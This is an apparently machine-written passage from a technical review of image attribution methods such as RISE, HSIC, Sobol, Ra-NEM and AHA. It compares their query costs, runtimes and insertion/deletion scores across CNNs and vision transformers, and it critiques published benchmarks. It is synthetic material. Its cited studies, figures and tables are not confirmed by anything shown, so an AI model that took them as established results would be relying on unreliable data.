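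The first half of that conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow. Ra-NEM's explainer receives the photograph only as the classifier's internal features. Randomizing the classifier's weights scrambles those features, so the map would change completely even if the explainer had only learned to outline objects from them. The test would detect an explainer that ignores the classifier's features, but Ra-NEM's explainer can't ignore them.

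AHA's explainer processes the photograph with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, and doesn't query the classifier unless the user refines the map. Randomising the classifier would therefore not change the one-pass map.

Schinagl and colleagues also applied an explainer trained for ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16. On the 5,000 photographs, its insertion minus deletion score fell only from 0.715 to 0.650. That is still above MDA's 0.624 and TIS's 0.565, even though both methods query the classifier they explain. Schinagl and colleagues see this as useful transfer between networks that rely on similar evidence, and they may be right. But it also means an explainer can get an excellent score without learning anything specific to the classifier it explains.

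In one test of AHA, researchers added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on the result. The altered classifier recognised all the sunglasses photographs that contained the circle. AHA's explainer, trained on the original classifier, still highlighted ordinary features of the class in its one-pass map. The map moved towards the circle over five refinement steps that used gradients from the altered classifier. A user who relied on the one-pass map would have seen a plausible explanation and missed the classifier's reliance on the circle.

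## Speed and faithfulness across architectures and query budgets

Papers on black-box attribution usually measure speed in queries because the count doesn't depend on the computer. The count also matters to users, who may pay by the query, but two methods with equal counts can take very different amounts of time. Faithfulness scores depend on the network, so a method that does well on an older convolutional network may do badly on a transformer.

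### From queries to seconds

The time for one map is roughly

time = overhead + queries / throughput

Throughput is the number of masked images that the network processes per second. Overhead is the work that doesn't grow with the number of queries, such as setting up the computation. The times that Novello and colleagues measured for ResNet50 allow a test of this model:

| Method | Queries | Seconds | Queries per second |
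|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, efficient | 764 | 0.956 | 799 |
| HSIC, accurate | 1,536 | 1.668 | 921 |
| Sobol | 3,936 (assumed) | 5.254 | 749 |
| RISE | 8,000 (assumed) | 8.427 | 949 |

The paper gives query counts only for HSIC. The other two counts come from the settings Fel and colleagues used a year earlier. They are probably right, because with 4,000 masks RISE would have run at only 475 queries a second, far below the other methods.

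The two HSIC rows differ by 772 queries and 0.712 seconds, which implies a throughput of about 1,080 queries a second and an overhead of about 0.25 seconds. At that rate and overhead, Sobol would take 3.9 seconds and RISE 7.6. The measured times are 35% and 10% longer, so these estimates are only approximate, but they confirm that HSIC is faster mainly because it makes fewer queries.

Overhead makes the saving in time smaller than the saving in queries. On the object detector YOLOv4, HSIC used 15% as many queries as the detector version of RISE but took 22% as long.

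The black-box methods probably didn't use the graphics card fully. SmoothGrad averaged 80 gradients in 0.063 seconds in this test, or about 1,270 gradients a second. A gradient takes roughly three times as much computation as a black-box query, because it needs a backward pass as well as a forward pass. The card could have handled well over 3,000 queries a second. Small batches or slow masking code may explain why the black-box methods ran slower than that.

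Some of the white-box times are also odd. Saliency took 0.360 seconds and Gradient-Input 0.023, although both compute a single gradient. A one-off start-up delay of about 34 seconds, averaged over the 100 timed explanations, would explain the gap.

The claim that HSIC is slightly faster than Integrated Gradients seems to rest on one slow measurement of Integrated Gradients. In the test behind that claim, RISE took 8 times as long as Integrated Gradients. When Møller and colleagues timed both methods on ResNet50, RISE took 200 times as long (9.235 seconds against 0.046). If RISE used 8,000 masks there and HSIC ran at the same rate, HSIC's 764 queries would take about 0.9 seconds, or 19 times as long as Integrated Gradients. HSIC would still be faster than RISE because it uses fewer queries.

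### RISE's time in three papers

The published times for RISE are 13.2, 8.4 and 12.8 seconds, but the last is an average over four networks. The table lists them separately, with an assumed 8,000 masks for each. Only Fel and colleagues confirm that number.

| Test | Graphics card | Network | Seconds | Queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues | Tesla P100 | ResNet50 | 13.19 | 607 |
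| Novello and colleagues | Quadro RTX 8000 | ResNet50 | 8.43 | 949 |
| Møller and colleagues | RTX 4090 | ResNet50 | 9.24 | 866 |
| | | ViT | 11.30 | 708 |
| | | ConvNeXt | 14.20 | 563 |
| | | VGG16 | 16.60 | 482 |

RISE took longer on the RTX 4090 than on the Quadro, even though the RTX 4090 is the newest and fastest of these cards, so the software, the batch size or the number of masks must have differed. Fel and colleagues used batches of 64 images and note that larger batches would be faster. The other two papers don't give a batch size.

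Runtime follows the number of queries more closely within a single test. Fel and colleagues measured 6.381 seconds for Sobol, and RISE took 2.07 times as long with 2.03 times as many queries. Runtime ratios are therefore useful when the methods run on the same computer and software, but times in seconds from different papers are hard to compare. Runtime also depends on the network, since RISE took 80% longer on VGG16 than on ResNet50 with the same graphics card.

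### Latency, throughput and price

Latency is the time one user waits for one map. It depends on how many queries can run at once and on whether later queries depend on earlier results, as they do in greedy search but not in RISE or HSIC.

Suppose an API charges $0.001 per image and answers in 0.2 seconds however many requests it receives at once, up to some limit. Greedy search over 64 regions with the two-part score takes 64 rounds and 4,160 queries.

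| Method | Queries | Price | Latency, 100 at once | Latency, 1,000 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 764 | $0.76 | 1.6 s | 0.2 s |
| Greedy search | 4,160 | $4.16 | 15.6 s | 12.8 s |
| RISE | 8,000 | $8.00 | 16.0 s | 1.6 s |

With a limit of 1,000 requests, RISE is eight times as fast as greedy search but costs almost twice as much. PhaseWin is a cheaper version of greedy search, but it also works in rounds, so it benefits less from parallel requests than expected from its query count.

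For a hospital with a million scans to process, total computing time matters more than latency. At the speeds Novello and colleagues measured, one GPU would need 98 days for RISE and 11 days for HSIC. Greedy search is at less of a disadvantage here, because the program can fill each batch with queries for many scans at different stages of the search.

### RISE and HSIC with the same number of queries

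The main HSIC comparison gives each method its own query budget, so it tests masks, formula and query count together. It can't show whether HSIC uses each query better than RISE does, but an equal-budget test would.

Novello and colleagues came closest when they tested deletion scores at different query counts, but they used only 100 photographs and left out insertion, on which RISE leads. With 1,000 photographs, the errors on the deletion scores were about 0.003 to 0.004, so with 100 they would be about 0.01. RISE and HSIC differed by only 0.008 or 0.009 in the main comparison. The error on the difference may be smaller because both methods explain the same photographs, but the test is still unlikely to support a firm conclusion.

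HSIC also draws its masks differently, using Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each variable into equal intervals and takes one value from each. If the midpoint of the range separates visible from hidden, each region is visible in exactly half of the masks when their number is even. This removes the chance variation that adds noise to RISE's maps.

For the four-patch classifier, f = 0.1 + 0.6 max(A, B) + 0.2 C, the standard error of RISE's score for the sky (D) is about 0.027 with 764 independent masks. Dividing by the actual number of masks that show the sky reduces it to about 0.014. Balanced masks would have a similar effect, so some of HSIC's stability may come from its sampling rather than from its measure of dependence.

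A fairer test would query the network once with each of 1,536 balanced masks and apply the RISE and HSIC formulas to the same outputs. This would require no additional queries for RISE and would separate the effect of the formula from that of the masks. The test should report both deletion and insertion, and should be repeated with fewer masks. No published comparison of RISE and HSIC does this.

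The formulas would still differ on regions that lower the class score, because HSIC, like a Sobol index, has no sign. If grass lowers the four-patch output instead of raising it, so that f = 0.3 + 0.6 max(A, B) − 0.2 C, HSIC still ranks the grass (C) above the sky (D), while RISE ranks the grass last.

| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| HSIC: A, B, C, D | 0.40 | 0.75 |
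| RISE: A, B, D, C | 0.35 | 0.80 |

RISE does better on both scores here, even with unlimited queries. Misleading regions of this kind and RISE's more spread-out maps may both contribute to its lead on insertion in real photographs.

### Hidden patches in convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network applies small filters at every position in the image, including masked positions, so it processes a black square as a black object with four sharp edges. In 2022, Jain, Salman and colleagues called the resulting distortion missingness bias. They found that blacking out parts of a photograph could shift a ResNet's predictions towards unrelated classes, such as "crossword puzzle".

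A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers called a token. Its attention layers accept any number of tokens, so the program can drop the tokens for hidden patches and keep the position labels of the rest. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer's predictions were much more stable when they dropped tokens this way.

The benefit comes from dropping the tokens. A transformer given black patches still has to process them, and this worked poorly in the breast MRI test by Poolpol and colleagues. Dropping tokens can also cause problems, because a network that saw only complete images in training may respond unpredictably to a small part of one.

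Dropping tokens also saves computation. ViT-B/16 divides a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches and adds one token for the class. If a mask hides half the patches, 99 tokens remain, and the layers do slightly less than half the usual arithmetic. ViT Shapley masks the attention instead, which hides the patches from the rest of the network but doesn't by itself save this work. Random masks leave different numbers of patches visible, so the program has to group masks of similar size to get the full saving.

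HSIC's masks suit this technique because each cell of the 7 by 7 grid covers exactly four ViT-B/16 patches and is either visible or hidden. RISE's masks have blurred borders and random shifts, so many patches are only partly dimmed and the program can't drop them. Dropping tokens with RISE would require sharp masks that line up with the patches.

This requires control over the network's input layer, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. A user who can only send images has to choose a fill, even if the classifier is a transformer.

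### RISE on four networks

RISE's scores in the test by Møller and colleagues differ greatly between networks, which its average score doesn't show. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better.

| Method | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.321 | 0.254 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 |
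| Smooth Pixel Mask | 0.436 | 0.474 | 0.251 | 0.384 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.506 |

RISE ranks first of nine methods on VGG16 and second on ResNet50, the two networks for which Petsiuk and colleagues chose its settings. It ranks seventh on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and sixth of eight on ViT. Ra-NEM, the trained explainer, ranks only fifth on VGG16 but first on the other three networks.

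Møller and colleagues suggest that RISE's smooth maps suit the older networks but not those that process images in patches. This is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. For example, with RISE, Integrated Gradients and Ra-NEM, more of the image had to be removed to change ConvNeXt's prediction than ResNet50's, so ConvNeXt seems to tolerate missing pixels better.

A network that stays confident under most masks also makes RISE's maps noisier. With 8,000 masks and half of the regions visible in each, chance variation in how often a region appears adds a standard error of about 0.003 if the average output is 0.3 and about 0.009 if it is 0.8. The differences between regions may also be smaller, because hiding half of the image changes the output less. Dividing each region's summed outputs by the number of masks in which it is visible would remove this source of noise, which makes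 it a simple test of the explanation.

The fills also affect RISE's low rank on ConvNeXt. Besides the usual black for deletion and blur for insertion, Møller and colleagues report results with the same fill for both scores, which reverse the order of RISE and Integrated Gradients:

| Method | Black for both | Blur for both | Black deletion, blur insertion | Blur deletion, black insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
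| RISE | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 | 0.212 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 | 0.019 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 | 0.259 |

The last column isn't in the paper, but it can be calculated from the other three if the photographs are the same. The first two columns together contain the same four scores as the last two, so the sum of the first two columns must equal the sum of the last two.

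Integrated Gradients scores 0.332 with the usual pair of fills and nearly zero with the opposite pair. The usual pair probably helps its scattered maps twice, because scattered black pixels quickly disrupt the network and scattered original pixels quickly restore detail to a blurred photograph. RISE's score changes much less. Møller and colleagues conclude that the ranking is stable across fills, which is true when both scores use the same fill, but not for RISE and Integrated Gradients once the usual pair is included.

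Such changes also occur between older architectures. In the test by Novello and colleagues, VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, had an insertion score of 0.527 on ResNet50, second only to RISE. On VGG16 it scored 0.241, ahead of only SmoothGrad. Both networks are convolutional and were trained on the same photographs.

### Eleven methods on three networks

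*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, compared eleven methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base and a transformer version of CLIP. It used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical collections from MedMNIST, and scored only correctly classified images. Occlusion was the only black-box method tested, so the study doesn't show how RISE, Sobol or HSIC would rank.

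Kowsar and colleagues ranked the methods on six metrics and averaged the ranks. SmoothGrad came first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and occlusion on CLIP. The ranks also varied with the type of image. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 on ImageNet but 7.78 on CT scans. They conclude that users should choose a method to suit the architecture and type of image.

The deletion and insertion scores in the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* support the general point. The table shows each method's insertion score minus its deletion score on ImageNet, with its rank among the eleven methods in brackets.

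| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.481 (1) | 0.264 (5) | 0.293 (2) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 (2) | 0.387 (1) | 0.136 (8) |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.443 (3) | 0.343 (2) | 0.329 (1) |
| Occlusion | 0.175 (9) | 0.162 (8) | 0.144 (7) |

Grad-CAM ranks first on one transformer and eighth on the other. Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad stays in the top three. Occlusion does poorly on all three networks by this measure, although it comes first on CLIP in the overall ranking.

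The overall rankings are less reliable than these scores. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the main paper gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 2.67, the best of any method. The supplement gives it 4.50, which follows from the scores listed there, and ranks Guided Backpropagation best.

The final ranks run from 1 to 12 although there are only eleven methods, and no method ranks second or third on ViT-Base. If each dataset counts equally, the published domain averages move occlusion from fifth to third on ViT-Base and leave it third on ResNet-50 and first on CLIP.

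The average rank also counts one set of numbers twice. PIC and AIC both restore a blurred image in the order given by the attribution map, but PIC measures the classifier's confidence and AIC measures whether its answer is correct. The supplement lists identical means and standard deviations for both on ImageNet with all three networks, which is very unlikely for two different measures.

Occlusion also has a sensitivity of exactly zero on ResNet-50, meaning that its map didn't change when the image changed slightly. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to its fixed sliding window, but a calculation error seems more likely, because the window is also fixed on ViT-Base and CLIP, where the sensitivity is 0.467 and 0.494. Such an error would give occlusion an undeserved first place on one of the six metrics.

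The medical results need similar caution. On RetinaMNIST and TissueMNIST, the ResNet-50 classifiers put nearly every image in the same class, and according to the supplement, PIC and AIC fail in such cases. All eleven methods score 0.500 on both.

Grad-CAM's different results on ViT-Base and CLIP could come from the patch size, the training or both. Kowsar and colleagues attribute the differences between the two models to training, on the grounds that both use patches of 32 by 32 pixels. But according to the supplement, the ImageNet version of ViT-Base uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so it has four times as many patches as it would at the larger size. For the medical images, "ViT-Base" refers to another network, MedViT-Base.

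Gevaert and colleagues had similarly found in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that results on one dataset don't necessarily carry over to another, and that methods with attractive theoretical properties don't necessarily do better than methods that need less computation. They recommend testing the candidates on the user's own task. This is good advice for someone with a fixed classifier, although they still have to choose a metric and a fill.

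### Settings that change the scores

Studies may also run the same method with very different settings. Petsiuk and colleagues tested occlusion with a window of 64 by 64 pixels, which hides 8% of the image. Novello and colleagues describe a window one seventh of the image's width, which hides 2%, and Kowsar and colleagues used 10 by 10 pixels, which hides 0.2%. A window that small may barely change the output, so occlusion's low scores in the last test are weak evidence about how larger windows would perform.

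For HSIC, grid size can matter more than the choice between methods. On MobileNetV2, changing the grid from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 lowered HSIC's insertion score by 0.062, which is more than RISE's lead over HSIC on that network (0.051).

The number of samples affects white-box methods too. For Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, Kowsar and colleagues describe 50 steps for each of 25 noisy images (1,250 gradients) in the main paper, but 25 steps for each of 5 images (125 gradients) in the supplement. The method did well on ImageNet, though the number of gradients it used is uncertain by a factor of ten.

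Increasing Ra-NEM's training budget has less effect once the budget is large enough. Going from four to eight masks per photograph raised its ResNet50 score from 0.596 to 0.617, a gain no larger than the spread between repeated runs with the same settings.

A developer who tunes a new method but leaves older ones at their 2018 settings gives the new method an advantage. In a fair comparison, the developer would try the same number of settings for each method, choose each method's settings on one set of photographs and report scores on another.

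### Queries, access and scores

The table lists query counts and scores from the main tests. Scores are comparable only within a test, because the networks, fills and regions differ between tests. Even within the HSIC test, Sobol's scores almost certainly come from the 2021 experiment.

| Test | Method | Queries per map | Access needed | Deletion, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsiuk and colleagues: ResNet50, constant and blurred fills | Occlusion | about 442 | outputs | 0.142, 0.662 |
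| | LIME | 1,000 | outputs | 0.122, 0.694 |
| | RISE | 8,000 | outputs | 0.108, 0.727 |
| Novello and colleagues: ResNet50, black fill | HSIC | 764 | outputs | 0.106, 0.470 |
| | HSIC | 1,536 | outputs | 0.105, 0.481 |
| | Sobol | 3,936 (assumed) | outputs | 0.121, 0.370 |
| | RISE | not stated | outputs | 0.114, 0.554 |
| Gu and colleagues: ResNet-101, superpixels | PhaseWin | about 900 | outputs | 0.156, 0.767 |
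| | HSIC | 1,536 | outputs | 0.223, 0.613 |
| | Greedy search | about 1,740 | outputs | 0.145, 0.793 |
| | RISE | 5,000 | outputs | 0.243, 0.608 |
| *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*: ResNet-50 | Occlusion | about 485 | outputs | 0.073, 0.248 |
| Møller and colleagues: ResNet50, black and blurred fills | Ra-NEM | one pass after training | gradients and internal features | difference 0.607 |
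| | RISE | not stated | outputs | difference 0.568 |
| Schinagl and colleagues: ViT-B/16, average of three fills | AHA, one pass | none after training | gradients during training | 0.138, 0.611 |
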